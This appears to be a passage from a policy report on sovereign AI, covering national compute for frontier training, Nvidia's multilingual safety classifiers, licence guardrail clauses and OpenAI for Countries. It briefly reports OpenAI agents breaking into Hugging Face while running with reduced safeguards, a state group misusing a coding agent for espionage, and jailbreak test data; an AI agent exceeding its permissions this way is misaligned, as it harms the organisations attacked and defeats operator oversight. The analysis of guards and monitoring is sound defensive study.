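Epoch AI has not published a larger estimate, but developers have almost certainly carried out larger runs since. A commenter on the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* made an informed guess of about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos, assuming 300 megawatts of chips running for three months at 40% utilisation. Epoch AI (2026) reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. If that growth continued after Grok 4, the largest run would have reached about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by late 2026.

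The table treats every GPU as a B200 and every site as a single cluster.

| GPUs | Example | Grok 4 (5 × 10^26) | Guess for Mythos (1.3 × 10^27) | Trend, late 2026 (4 × 10^27) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Deutsche Telekom's Munich site | 2 years | 5 years | 16 years |
| 18,000 | Mistral's site south of Paris | 13 months | 3 years | 9 years |
| 70,000 | first stage of Stargate UAE | 3.5 months | 9 months | 2.3 years |
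| 100,000 | one planned EU gigafactory | 2.4 months | 6 months | 19 months |
| 260,000 | South Korea's full target | 4 weeks | 2.4 months | 7 months |

These training times are uncertain. They would be 40% longer if utilisation were 25%, as in the Soofi S run. Training with 8-bit numbers, as the forum commenter assumes for Mythos, could nearly halve them.

A two-year run would make little sense in any case, because methods improve in the meantime. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. A developer facing a 24-month run could wait eight months and then do the equivalent run in 12, finishing after 20 months instead of 24. If a run takes T months today, waiting w months first gives a total of:

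w + T × 2^(−w/8)

Waiting shortens the total whenever T is more than 8 ÷ ln 2, or about 11.5 months. Epoch AI uses a fuller model that also accounts for better chips and growing budgets, and estimates that the longest sensible run is about nine months. Finishing in nine months takes about 27,000 B200s for a run the size of Grok 4's, 70,000 for one the size estimated for Mythos, and 215,000 for one the size projected by the trend for late 2026.

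The Munich and Paris sites are too small even for the first of these. South Korea's 260,000 GPUs would be enough for all three, but the target date for having them is 2030. If frontier training runs keep growing fivefold a year, a cluster that could do the largest 2025 run in four weeks would need 20 weeks for the largest 2026 run and nearly two years for the largest 2027 run.

National developers' training runs have so far been much smaller. SK Telecom pretrained A.X K1, its entry in the first round of South Korea's state contest, on 1,024 to 1,536 H200 GPUs for about 73 days. Training the model's 33 billion active parameters on about 10 trillion tokens took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 1/250 of Grok 4's training compute.

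### What a frontier run needs besides chips

The GPUs in a training run each work on a different batch of text and must then combine their corrections to the parameters, usually after every step. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, the corrections come to 2 terabytes. Sending them between two cities at 100 gigabits a second would take 160 seconds, while a step typically takes seconds. Within one site, each GPU has its own fast connection, so the exchange is much quicker. Developers can train across several sites if they lay much faster fibre between them or combine the corrections less often, but both make training harder.

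Divided ownership matters most for South Korea, whose 260,000 GPUs will have five separate owners. Naver will have the largest share, 60,000, which could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in four months but would need more than ten months for one the estimated size of Mythos's. India's subsidised GPUs are of several makes and belong to many competing cloud companies, so their total number is a poor guide to the largest model India could train.

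Power is the next constraint. By Kress's figures, 215,000 GPUs need about 600 megawatts, 14 times the capacity of Mistral's largest site. The site Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power and cost about $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. It was the world's largest until Colossus 2 in Tennessee overtook it. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models how shortages of different inputs interact. A country that buys chips faster than it adds electricity and cooling water soon reaches a limit. Skilled staff are slow and expensive to train, and although a country can recruit them abroad, its rivals can do the same.

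The final run is also only part of the cost. At $4 per GPU-hour, repeating Grok 4's training would cost about $700 million. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went into experiments rather than final training runs or serving users. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development that year and was projected to spend $9 billion in 2025. A government that pays only for the final run has to get the design right the first time or copy a published training recipe.

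Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 (Epoch AI's *Data Insights*), a rate that would use up the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget in 11 days.

Training text is the smallest of these obstacles for a general model, because Nvidia and others release trillions of tokens for free. But frontier developers also use large private collections of tasks and worked solutions in post-training, and a new national laboratory would have to build or buy its own.

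### Who already has the use of the chips

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a cluster's location does not determine who uses it, because customers can rent many clusters remotely. Nobody publishes a worldwide figure for how much national capacity is already committed, but examples from individual countries give some idea. Of the planned Gulf capacity with a known user, 93% is for American companies. Malaysian operators had reserved much of their capacity for Chinese customers before the November rule. In France, Mistral's second site is for running models, and Nvidia appears to rent part of the first. About four fifths of South Korea's GPUs will go to companies, mostly for designing chips, cars and robots.

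Government systems are often for running models too. The CNAS index includes a $3.54 billion sovereign cloud that Oracle provides for public services in Abu Dhabi, with more than 4,000 Blackwell GPUs. Even if the emirate stopped those services and used every chip for training, a run the size of Grok 4's would take five years.

This puts the countries in very different positions:

| Country or region | Likely position up to the end of 2027 | Main obstacle to frontier training |
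|---|---|---|
| United States | trains at the frontier | none |
| China | trains close behind it | access to the best chips |
| South Korea | could repeat a 2025 frontier run | most GPUs have not arrived, and they have several owners |
| UAE | hosts enough GPUs to repeat one | OpenAI is the tenant, and Washington controls the supply |
| France | trains large models below the frontier | the size of Mistral's sites |
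| Saudi Arabia | could train large models | staff, money and licences |
| Japan, India | train mid-sized models from scratch | no sufficiently large cluster known to be available for one run |
| Germany | trains small models from scratch | the same |
| Southeast Asia | adapts and serves foreign models | licences, and few GPUs set aside for national use |

South Korea has the best chance of joining the first two. The $3.5 billion that its government plans to spend on frontier models from March 2027 would buy the equivalent of about 43,000 B200s at this year's prices. If the government gave all of them to one team, they could repeat Grok 4's training in under six months, but frontier models would have advanced beyond Grok 4 by then.

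The same two countries, the United States and China, account for nearly all the compute used to train the notable models in Epoch AI's database, according to a tally by country in *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that the number of national models trained from scratch has roughly doubled each year, but all of them are far behind the frontier and about two thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters. Nvidia's programme has so far spread the capacity to train small and mid-sized models, and to run larger ones.

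### Consequences for agreements and oversight

If more states could train frontier models, an agreement to limit dangerous training would need more signatures and more trust. Going from two parties to six raises the number of relationships to manage from one to 15. Competition could make agreement harder still. In Clancy and Naugle's model, once governments decide how much to build by watching their rivals, each expansion prompts another. Rivals also gain a reason to attack each other's data centres and power supplies, as Iran did in the Gulf. The model is a diagram of causes and effects without numbers, and it covers rivalry rather than treaties. It therefore supports the worry but doesn't show how many parties an agreement could include.

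Monitoring the largest training runs looks feasible for now, because a site that draws 600 megawatts is hard to hide. A research institute has used satellite images and public documents to locate 44% of the world's AI computing power, and intelligence agencies could presumably find more.

But the compute needed to reach any fixed level of ability keeps falling. If it halves every eight months, then by November 2026 matching Grok 4's performance took a quarter of the compute originally used to train it, which 10,000 B200s could supply in six months. National data centres can therefore fall further behind the frontier and still become able to train models with abilities that worried governments a year or two earlier. Inspectors who watched only the largest sites would miss these training runs.

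Open-weight models spread dangerous abilities faster than data centres do. Anyone can download and adapt Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Claude Mythos 5 in the British hacking tests. Limits on training compute don't stop people from using weights that are already public.

Dependence on American chips limits how far national data centres spread the capacity to train frontier models. CNAS writes that building them "only shifts exposure from one layer of the U.S. tech stack to another", and it doubts that any sovereign computing project outside China can be wholly independent of American technology in the near term. An agreement on frontier training could use this dependence, because Nvidia knows who buys its chips and the United States can refuse to license more for a state that breaks the terms. Chinese suppliers offer only a partial alternative. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at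 Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

This form of control has weaknesses. It affects future deliveries much more than chips already installed, and the single government that holds it can use it for other purposes, such as rewarding allies. Using it also encourages other countries to escape it. CNAS says more countries are training their own models from scratch because they fear being cut off, and it advises Washington to make access "more predictable, transparent, and reliable". The think tank has a strategic reason to say this, because it wants countries to keep building on American technology, but the reaction to the Claude cut-off in June 2026 supports its argument.

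Wider ownership of computers also benefits safety. Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that states hosting AI computing power are better placed than others to regulate AI. Woodward and Rogoyski make the best case for domestic capacity as protection against outside pressure. They recommend that smaller states control the computers on which they run models and pool resources with their neighbours for anything larger. They also attribute much of the near-term risk to how organisations deploy and contain models, which a country can test on its own machines without having trained the model. Even so, no country can separate entirely from the research, supply chains and data on which AI depends (Brookings, 2026).

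Countries can get most of these benefits by running models, without the training capacity that causes most of the difficulties for an agreement. A few servers are enough to test Kimi K3.1 Pro. A cluster of 1,000 B200s could serve Soofi S to a whole civil service but would need 20 years to repeat Grok 4's training. A limit on the size of connected clusters could therefore preserve most of the benefits. Inspectors would have to check the links between sites as well as the number of chips at each, because an operator could join several permitted clusters into one large enough for a frontier run.

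## Content-safety classifiers adapted to national cultures

A country that runs a model on its own computers has to decide which requests the model should refuse. The developer can train refusals into the model, add a guard model that labels prompts and answers as safe or unsafe, or both. Nvidia gives away several guard models and built the training data for one of them to fit eight cultures outside the English-speaking world.

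The guard receives a list of forbidden categories together with the conversation. In an example from NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* (2025), a user writes in Hindi that they need an AK-47 for self-defence. The guard labels the message unsafe and gives the category as guns and illegal weapons. The chatbot declines and suggests pepper spray or a self-defence class, and the guard labels this answer safe. The operator's software can use these labels to stop an unsafe prompt before it reaches the main model, or an unsafe answer before it reaches the user.

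Safety classifiers matter more outside English because many models answer less safely in other languages. In *CultureGuard* (2025), Joshi, Paul and colleagues sent the same harmful prompts to a range of open models in nine languages. A small Nvidia model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-4B, answered safely 97% of the time in English but only 36% in Hindi. Google's Gemma 2 27B answered safely about 95% of the time or more in all nine languages.

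Translating an English safety classifier's training examples into Hindi or Arabic helps a great deal but misses whatever is specific to a place. "Where can I buy a bottle of wine tonight?" is an ordinary question in France but a request for help with a crime in Kuwait, which bans alcohol. Translation can also miss local insults, because a word that humiliates people in one country may have a harmless dictionary meaning, such as the name of a vegetable. It also misses local slang for drugs and weapons, which no English collection contains.

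### How Nvidia built CultureGuard

Nvidia started from an English collection of prompts and answers already labelled safe or unsafe, and put it through four stages:

1. A language model separated the examples tied to a particular culture from the general ones. A request for another joke about Jews went into the first group, and a question about how to rob a house into the second. GPT-4o, which Nvidia used as a check, agreed with 95% of these decisions.
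2. Mixtral 8x22B, a Mistral model, rewrote the culture-bound examples for each target culture, still in English. It changed names, places, food and festivals but kept the intent. For India, the joke about Jews became one about Sardars, a term for Sikh men. Nvidia chose Mixtral partly because it does not refuse to rewrite harmful text. Four models then voted on each result, and Nvidia kept it only if the majority agreed with the original label.
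3. Google Translate put the examples into the target languages.
4. Nvidia translated each example back into English and had an older English guard label both versions. It discarded the example if the labels differed. A language model also graded the translations, and Nvidia dropped those that scored below 3.5 out of 5.

Nvidia added 10,000 invented jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules, and translated those too. The finished dataset has 386,661 examples in English, Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Thai. Nvidia used it to adapt Meta's Llama 3.1 8B by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged.

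The resulting guard has 23 categories. Most are what one would expect, such as violence, weapons, drugs, self-harm, hate, harassment, fraud and malware. A few are much vaguer, including "Unauthorized Advice", "Immoral/Unethical" and "Political/Misinformation/Conspiracy".

The vote in the second stage has the side effect of removing examples whose correct label differs between cultures. If the English collection labels the question about wine safe, and the four models correctly label Mixtral's adaptation for Kuwait unsafe, the labels no longer match and Nvidia discards the example. The guard can therefore learn the local names for harms that English speakers already recognise, but hardly ever that one country forbids what another allows. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of categories may miss harms specific to a culture. They also found that Mixtral sometimes returned the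 text unchanged or adapted it only superficially, and GPT-4o gave the adaptations an average score of 3.74 out of 5.

Language is also a poor substitute for country. Arabic is spoken both in Kuwait, which bans alcohol, and in Lebanon, which makes wine. And while Nvidia's Japanese personas at least start from census data, CultureGuard relies on a language model, Mixtral, to describe each culture.

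### What cultural adaptation added

Joshi and colleagues score guards by the F1 measure, which combines two shares. Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful messages that the guard flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A guard with 90% precision and 80% recall scores 85. The table compares three versions of Nvidia's guard with PolyGuard, a multilingual guard from researchers outside Nvidia. The final version adds the jailbreaks and stricter filtering. All rows except the last are for prompts.

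| Test | Translation only | With cultural adaptation | Final version | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's own test set | 84.8 | 85.6 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| PolyGuardPrompts | 74.9 | 78.9 | 79.3 | 84.7 |
| RTP-LX | 90.4 | 89.9 | 91.5 | 87.0 |
| MultiJail | 92.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 | 93.7 |
| XSafety | 59.9 | 62.9 | 67.0 | 64.5 |
| Aya Red-teaming | 93.8 | 94.9 | 96.8 | 95.5 |
| Average, including two tests of answers | 81.7 | 82.8 | 84.2 | 83.1 |

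Nvidia's earlier English guard averaged 64.2 on the same tests, so plain translation accounts for most of the improvement. Cultural adaptation added 1.1 points, and even that gain probably had little to do with culture. The largest gain was on PolyGuardPrompts, where the average for the nine languages rose by 4.0 points, but the English score rose by 3.7 even though the English examples needed no adapting. On RTP-LX, which people translated and annotated by hand to capture culturally specific insults, adaptation lowered the score by half a point. The best evidence for adaptation is the culture-bound part of Nvidia's own test set, where the score for prompts rose from 93.0 to 94.8, although the same pipeline produced both that test set and the training data.

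Nvidia's final guard narrowly beats PolyGuard overall, and each does best on the test its own developers made. Nvidia's licence permits commercial use, which is a practical advantage for a company or ministry. Joshi and colleagues consider PolyGuard's commercial status doubtful because GPT-4o generated its labels.

### Weaker languages, mixed speech and false alarms

Other guards lose far more accuracy outside English. These are F1 scores for prompts on Nvidia's test set:

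| Guard | English | German | Arabic | Hindi | Japanese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CultureGuard, final version | 86.5 | 85.3 | 84.8 | 84.1 | 85.4 | 84.1 |
| PolyGuard | 86.3 | 86.0 | 84.5 | 82.1 | 85.1 | 83.5 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (IBM) | 85.2 | 81.8 | 72.6 | 70.1 | 77.8 | 46.3 |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 71.6 | 66.9 | 65.5 | 64.6 | 70.9 | 65.5 |
| Nvidia's earlier English guard | 86.3 | 65.8 | 56.5 | 59.0 | 50.0 | 58.4 |

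IBM's content-safety classifier is nearly as good as Nvidia's in English but close to useless in Thai, so an operator in Bangkok could not rely on English scores when choosing between them.

The small drop for CultureGuard probably understates the real one, because Google Translate produced both the test prompts and the training examples. On the hand-translated RTP-LX, the same guard scores 96.2 in English, 88.9 in Arabic and 84.0 in Thai. The 12-point gap between English and Thai is five times as large as on Nvidia's own test. Nvidia ran all of these comparisons, though outsiders wrote most of the tests.

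Joshi and colleagues also tested the guard on languages it had not been trained on. The published averages imply that it lost only about a point on eight of them, and Nvidia concludes that it works in more than 20 languages. But the eight were Italian, Korean, Dutch, Czech, Danish, Finnish, Hebrew and Brazilian Portuguese. All of these have plenty of text online, so the result is weak evidence that the guard works in languages with less, such as Odia or Javanese.

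Machine translation also produces standard prose, which is not how people write to a chatbot. Indians who type Hindi in Latin letters often switch to English mid-sentence, and Singaporeans mix Malay, Tamil and Chinese words into English, a variety known as Singlish. In 2024, Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, built a classifier for Singlish called LionGuard and found that it did better on Singlish than widely used moderation services not trained for Singapore. This suggests that general-purpose classifiers are less accurate on mixed language, which a test in standard Hindi or Malay would not reveal.

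Several of these tests cannot detect false alarms. Joshi and colleagues publish both recall and F1 for MultiJail, XSafety and Aya Red-teaming. Outside English, the precision calculated from these two figures is 100% for every guard, even the worst ones. Presumably these collections contain no safe prompts in those languages, so a guard that flagged every message would get a perfect score.

XSTest, an English collection, is more useful here. It has 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that look dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Content Safety Model*, the documentation for a guard released in March 2026, gives an accuracy of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.77. Together, these scores imply about 112 mistakes, of which about 100 were false alarms, so the guard wrongly flagged roughly 40% of the harmless prompts. The same calculation gives about 23% for its successor,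 released in June.

Ordinary messages are much easier to classify than XSTest's trick questions, but there are far more of them. Suppose a ministry's chatbot receives 100,000 messages a day, of which 100 are harmful. A guard that catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 3% of the rest blocks 90 harmful messages and about 3,000 harmless ones. If false alarms are more common in a minority language, its speakers get worse public service.

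### Later guards let the operator write the rules

Nvidia has released three more guards since CultureGuard, all based on Google's Gemma 3 4B and half the size of the Llama version:

| Guard | Released | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | November 2025 | the operator can write the policy, and the guard can reason before it answers |
| Nemotron 3 Content Safety | March 2026 | judges an image together with the text, in nine languages |
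| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | June 2026 | combines both, and adds Dutch, Italian and Korean |

The first date comes from NVIDIA's *nemotron-content-safety-reasoning-4b* (2026). NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) reports that the June guard model scores 0.80 on PolyGuardPrompts, 0.89 on RTP-LX and 0.95 on MultiJail, all within 0.01 of the March model's scores. Multilingual accuracy has hardly changed, so the main progress is in custom policies.

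NVIDIA illustrates operator-supplied policies with a question about using dietary supplements to lower cholesterol. The guard classifies the question as unsafe under the standard categories. When the operator supplies a policy that forbids instructions on drugs and self-harm but allows general advice on health and diet, the guard classifies the same question as safe. A Kuwaiti operator could handle the question about wine in the same way, by adding a sentence on alcohol to the policy. This avoids CultureGuard's main weakness, which is that a country's rules have to be in the training data.

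The guard doesn't follow such policies perfectly. It scored between 0.72 and 1.00 on five sets of rules for settings such as a public prosecutor's office and a book publisher. Letting it reason first raised its score on a games developer's rules from 0.72 to 0.83 but lowered its score on a film producer's from 0.86 to 0.73, so an operator has to test each policy separately.

Language coverage is still limited in several of the countries that buy Nvidia's chips. The June guard officially supports only Hindi among India's 22 constitutional languages. It supports Thai but not Indonesian, Malay or Vietnamese.

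### Who writes the categories

Nvidia supplies a default list of hazard categories, but whoever runs the safety classifier can change it. Even the 2025 version takes its categories from the operator's instruction, which may include hazards that were not in its training data. An operator can therefore change what a national chatbot will discuss with as little as one line of text and no retraining, and users see only a refusal.

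Some governments would have good reasons to add categories to a safety classifier. India punishes certain public insults based on caste, and Germany punishes Holocaust denial. Nvidia's hate category may cover both, but an operator could reasonably want to list them explicitly. Thailand punishes insulting the king with up to 15 years in prison, and a Thai operator could add a category for that just as easily. It could also keep the existing list and interpret the "Political/Misinformation/Conspiracy" category as broadly as the government wanted.

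A guard is better suited to censorship than governments' long-used keyword filters because it can recognise criticism that avoids the forbidden words. It also returns a category for each message, so an operator that records the output with users' names would have a list of people who asked about forbidden subjects. The technology favours neither censors nor dissidents, so what matters is whether the state publishes the policy and lets someone outside the government test it.

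Such a test could use pairs of requests, such as one for a letter praising the government's response to a flood and one for a letter criticising it. If the chatbot writes only the first, something in the system is blocking criticism of the government, but outsiders could not tell whether it was the guard or the main model without access to both. Nvidia's guards are open, so outsiders usually lack only the operator's policy.

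Public bodies in both regions have already built their own guards. LionGuard's categories, such as hate, self-harm and violence, are conventional. In Qatar, a state-backed research institute developed FanarGuard, which grades Arabic answers for cultural fit as well as harm. Cultural fit is a reasonable requirement for an Arabic chatbot, but it is much harder to define than violence and so leaves more room for political judgement.

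The people affected have had little part in Nvidia's own work. On its form for the March 2026 guard, Nvidia answers "None" in the field for the participation of "adversely impacted groups" in design and testing. Human annotators labeled some of the data, but all the human-written prompts were in English.

### What these classifiers cannot judge

A content-safety classifier, or guard, checks whether a text is offensive, illegal or otherwise against policy. It doesn't measure what the main model can do. For example, a guard may well flag an explicit request for malware, but its score doesn't show whether the main model could write working malware. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also run it without the guard.

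Finding out what a model will help with requires testing the model itself. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) gives the example of a defence analyst who asks a model to summarise public reports of an accident at a chemical plant, then asks how to cause one, supposedly for a training exercise. In October 2026 Nvidia and its partners released Model Risk Bench, a set of tests for the risks of open models in companies. Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) describes additional tests for risks that no public test covered. Each of these tests pairs a request the model should refuse with a similar one it should fulfil, so a model cannot do well by refusing everything. Scale AI then improved Nemotron's results with post-training, a service it sells, so it has a commercial interest in those results.

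Guards are even less able to catch software agents that act against their operator's wishes. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running commands and exchanging files, and a classifier trained on insults and illegal requests could easily pass every message as safe. To address this problem, Nvidia launched its Open Agent Safety Platform in September, after that attack and similar incidents at other companies (ABC News, *Nvidia releases software to prevent AI security incidents*, 2026). Its main part, OpenShell, denies an agent access to files, networks and passwords unless the operator has granted it, and enforces this from outside the agent's process (NVIDIA, *OpenShell*). The platform also includes a companion product, Sentry, and monitoring on separate hardware.

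## Safety conditions in national AI deals, from Nvidia to OpenAI for Countries

Nvidia offers guard models and OpenShell to anyone, but national customers don't have to use such tools unless a licence, contract or law requires it. The published terms for chips in the Gulf set conditions only on security (who gets access), not on safety (how models behave and how developers test them). Suppliers can also impose safety conditions themselves. Nvidia put one in the licence for its open models but later removed it. OpenAI, which runs its models for its customers, has kept several.

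### What Nvidia's model licences forbid

NVIDIA's Open Model License of June 2024 prohibited any use that breaks the law, including illegal surveillance and harassment (NVIDIA, 2024). It encouraged users to reduce bias and avoid harm to vulnerable groups, but did not require them to. The ban on illegal use adds little to national law, because a government that has legalised mass surveillance could use the model for it without breaching the licence.

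By April 2025, NVIDIA (2025) had added a condition that anyone who disabled or weakened a model's safety guardrail automatically lost the right to use the model. In October, NVIDIA (2025) softened this condition to let users keep that right if they put in a similar guardrail suited to their purpose. Both versions moved the ban on unlawful use to a separate page, NVIDIA's *Trustworthy AI* (2024).

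In December 2025, NVIDIA (2025) wrote a Nemotron licence that had neither the guardrail clause nor the ban. NVIDIA (2026) used nearly identical terms for a general agreement in April 2026. The next month, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that future Nemotron models would use OpenMDW-1.1, its short standard licence for AI models. By August, 19 Nvidia models used it, including Nemotron 3 Ultra, according to Dolan (2026) in *For Approval*. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning* (2026) lists the same licence for a model released that month.

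| Licence | Limits on use | Does removing a guardrail end it? | Can Nvidia change the terms later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Model License, June 2024 | no unlawful use | no | yes, to comply with the law |
| The same, April 2025 | no unlawful use | yes | yes, to comply with the law |
| The same, October 2025 | no unlawful use | yes, unless the user substitutes a similar one | yes, to comply with the law |
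| Nemotron Open Model License, December 2025 | export and sanctions law only | no | no |
| Open Model Agreement, April 2026 | export and sanctions law only | no | no |
| OpenMDW-1.1, May 2026 | none | no | no |

Models released under an older licence keep it unless Nvidia changes it, so the guardrail clause still covers some of them.

The April 2025 wording was awkward for national developers. Continued pretraining on Hindi or Japanese text can unintentionally weaken the refusals that the original developer trained into a model. The licence does not make clear whether such refusals count as a guardrail. If they do, a developer could have lost its rights just by training the model in a national language.

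Use limits also conflict with openness. Dolan, a lawyer at the Linux Foundation, has asked the Open Source Initiative to approve OpenMDW-1.1. The initiative's definition of open source does not allow a licence to discriminate against any field of endeavour, so a licence that banned the use of a model for surveillance or weapons would not qualify.

All six licences keep one condition that protects developers from lawsuits. A user who sues anyone claiming that the model infringes a patent or copyright loses the right to use it. For example, a newspaper group that ran its archive search on Nemotron would lose the model if it sued over the articles in its training text. Dolan writes that the only substantive change from the previous version of OpenMDW was to extend this rule from patents to copyright.

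### Whether Nvidia could enforce a condition after download

A ministry that downloaded a Nemotron model in the summer of 2025 and trained away its refusals would have lost its licence immediately. Nvidia could not have detected this from the model, because a model running on the ministry's own computers sends nothing back. If Nvidia had found out another way, it would have had to sue in Santa Clara County, California, where the ministry could have claimed state immunity. Even if Nvidia had won, the ministry would still have had the files. The termination clause was a more serious threat to companies with customers or assets in the United States.

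Nvidia has more influence over such a ministry through its chips. It put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in 2025 over suspected smuggling to China, and could in principle do the same to a customer that removed guardrails. But the Megaspeed case was about security, and Nvidia doesn't threaten to withhold chips in any of the licences.

The older licences also gave Nvidia a legal power to suspend use. If it changed the terms to comply with new regulation, users had to accept the new terms or stop using the model. If the US government had extended its June 2026 order on Anthropic's models to open ones, Nvidia could have told foreign users of its older models to stop. The December 2025 licence is irrevocable, which benefits countries that want control over their AI. With that revision, Nvidia gave up both a safety condition and a power to interfere with foreign users.

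Some of Nvidia's safety work reaches customers without any condition. NVIDIA reports that it used a guard model to remove harmful material from one Nemotron model's training data, which benefits everyone who downloads that model. *Nemotron 3 Content Safety* documents a guard that Nvidia releases as a separate model, but none of the main models' licences requires anyone to run it. Nvidia's commercial software has stricter terms than its current open models. The software licence that NVIDIA (2026) issued in May still requires users to follow the Trustworthy AI page, so a paying customer may not use the software unlawfully.

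### OpenAI for Countries

In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) offered governments a different kind of sovereign AI. The company would help build data centres in their countries, provide citizens with a version of ChatGPT adapted to their language and culture, and set up a national fund for start-ups with local and OpenAI money. In return, partner countries would invest in Stargate, the data-centre venture that OpenAI leads in the United States. OpenAI would coordinate the projects with the US government and wanted ten in the first phase.

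By late 2026 the deals varied widely:

| Partner | Date | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | May 2025 | Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre |
| Estonia | running by February 2026 | a pilot of ChatGPT for students, using the local curriculum |
| Malta | May 2026 | free ChatGPT Plus for citizens |
| Abu Dhabi | November 2026 | four agreements on government services, energy, investment and education |
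| Chile | November 2026 | a non-binding plan to train civil servants and help start-ups |

This list is incomplete. In 2025 OpenAI also announced data-centre projects in Norway and Britain, and *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has courted Canada. The Chilean agreement commits neither side to invest or buy anything, so it differs greatly from the exchange of data centres that OpenAI first proposed.

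OpenAI promised to spread "democratic AI". Its definition includes people's freedom to choose how they use AI, free competition, and "the prevention of government use of AI to amass control". The company also argued that the programme would help the United States counter China's influence, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025).

The first partner was the Emirates, where hereditary rulers govern and political parties are illegal, so OpenAI did not require partners to be democracies. Emiratis may well be better off using ChatGPT than a Chinese model or a state chatbot, but their access to it doesn't stop the government from using AI to strengthen its control. In Abu Dhabi's first pilot under its new plan for machine-readable government, AI helps check food imports against regulations and officials make the final decisions, according to Free Press Journal's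 *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government*. This use is fairly harmless, but OpenAI would face a harder decision if a ministry asked for help with policing or monitoring speech.

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) sets rules for that case. It prohibits uses such as mass surveillance, persecution and manipulation in every deployment, including those for governments. Localisation may change ChatGPT's language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts". If local law requires OpenAI to leave something out, ChatGPT must tell the user in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why. A Thai user who asked about the king would at least learn that the law had limited the answer. By contrast, an operator that adds a category to an open guard model doesn't have to tell anyone.

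### What OpenAI can enforce and a chip seller can't

When OpenAI runs a model for a government, it can check requests for misuse, change the model's rules everywhere at once, close an account or withhold a new model, but Nvidia can do none of this with a GPU it has sold.

The best evidence that such control works comes from Anthropic, which also hosts its own models. In September 2025 it discovered that a group backed by the Chinese state was using its coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic could detect the campaign because the requests went through its own systems, but a few intrusions had already succeeded by then. Hosting therefore gives a supplier a chance to stop misuse but doesn't guarantee that it will do so in time. If the spies had run an open-weight model on their own machines,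 its developer would not have seen their requests.

OpenAI's security principles for the programme include both security and safety conditions. The security condition is that OpenAI must approve every person and organisation with access to its models. OpenAI also evaluates the risks before it deploys each new model, and warns that some advanced models may be too risky for certain locations. This is mainly a safety condition, but OpenAI applies it to itself and doesn't require a partner government to test anything or report accidents. A government may also receive the newest model late or not at all.

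These safeguards depend on trust in OpenAI. The company wrote the rules and can revise them, and it mentions no outside body that checks compliance in its explanation of them. There is some reason for caution, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026 while running with reduced safeguards.

The control that lets a supplier enforce a rule also lets it cut off a country's access. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the customers who lost Anthropic's models in June 2026 had no contractual remedy. Washington could give OpenAI a similar order, and having the data centre in the customer's country would not help if OpenAI controlled the model inside it.

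### Complete packages and models with fewer strings

The US government also promotes exports of complete AI packages through a programme created by an executive order in July 2025. The packages combine chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications. The order lists protection against attacks on the models but does not require tests of how they behave. The Commerce Department now calls the programme the American SI Exports Program, where SI stands for super intelligence, the administration's term for AI. OpenAI is one of the programme's anchor partners, and its *Introducing OpenAI for Chile* names the programme as a supporter of that agreement. Constantin adds that Washington has pushed federal financing for such exports.

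The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 asks six companies, including Nvidia and OpenAI, to set up safety teams and hire outside auditors, Reuters reported in December. The companies' commitments would affect a customer in Chile or Abu Dhabi only if the auditors also examined exported systems.

In September 2026, Nvidia and the American software company Palantir launched a package that companies can use to manage their supply chains. It combines Palantir's software for organising a company's data with Nemotron models and Nvidia's planning software. Nvidia is the first customer, since each of its Vera Rubin racks has 1.3 million parts to track. Buyers can run everything on their own premises. According to *Nvidia and Palantir are selling a sovereign AI stack* (Stanciuc, 2026), "sovereign" here means that customers keep control of their data, while the two American companies control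 the models, software and chips. This is a fair description of Palantir's software and the hardware, but it goes too far on the models, because a customer can keep and modify a copy of Nemotron whatever happens to the partnership.

Chinese open-weight models have a reputation for carrying the fewest conditions. Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0 and DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, neither of which restricts what the model may be used for. Dolan names these as the two approved licences most similar to OpenMDW, so a country that chooses Qwen3 or R1 over a current Nemotron model gains hardly any legal freedom, though it does avoid an American supplier.

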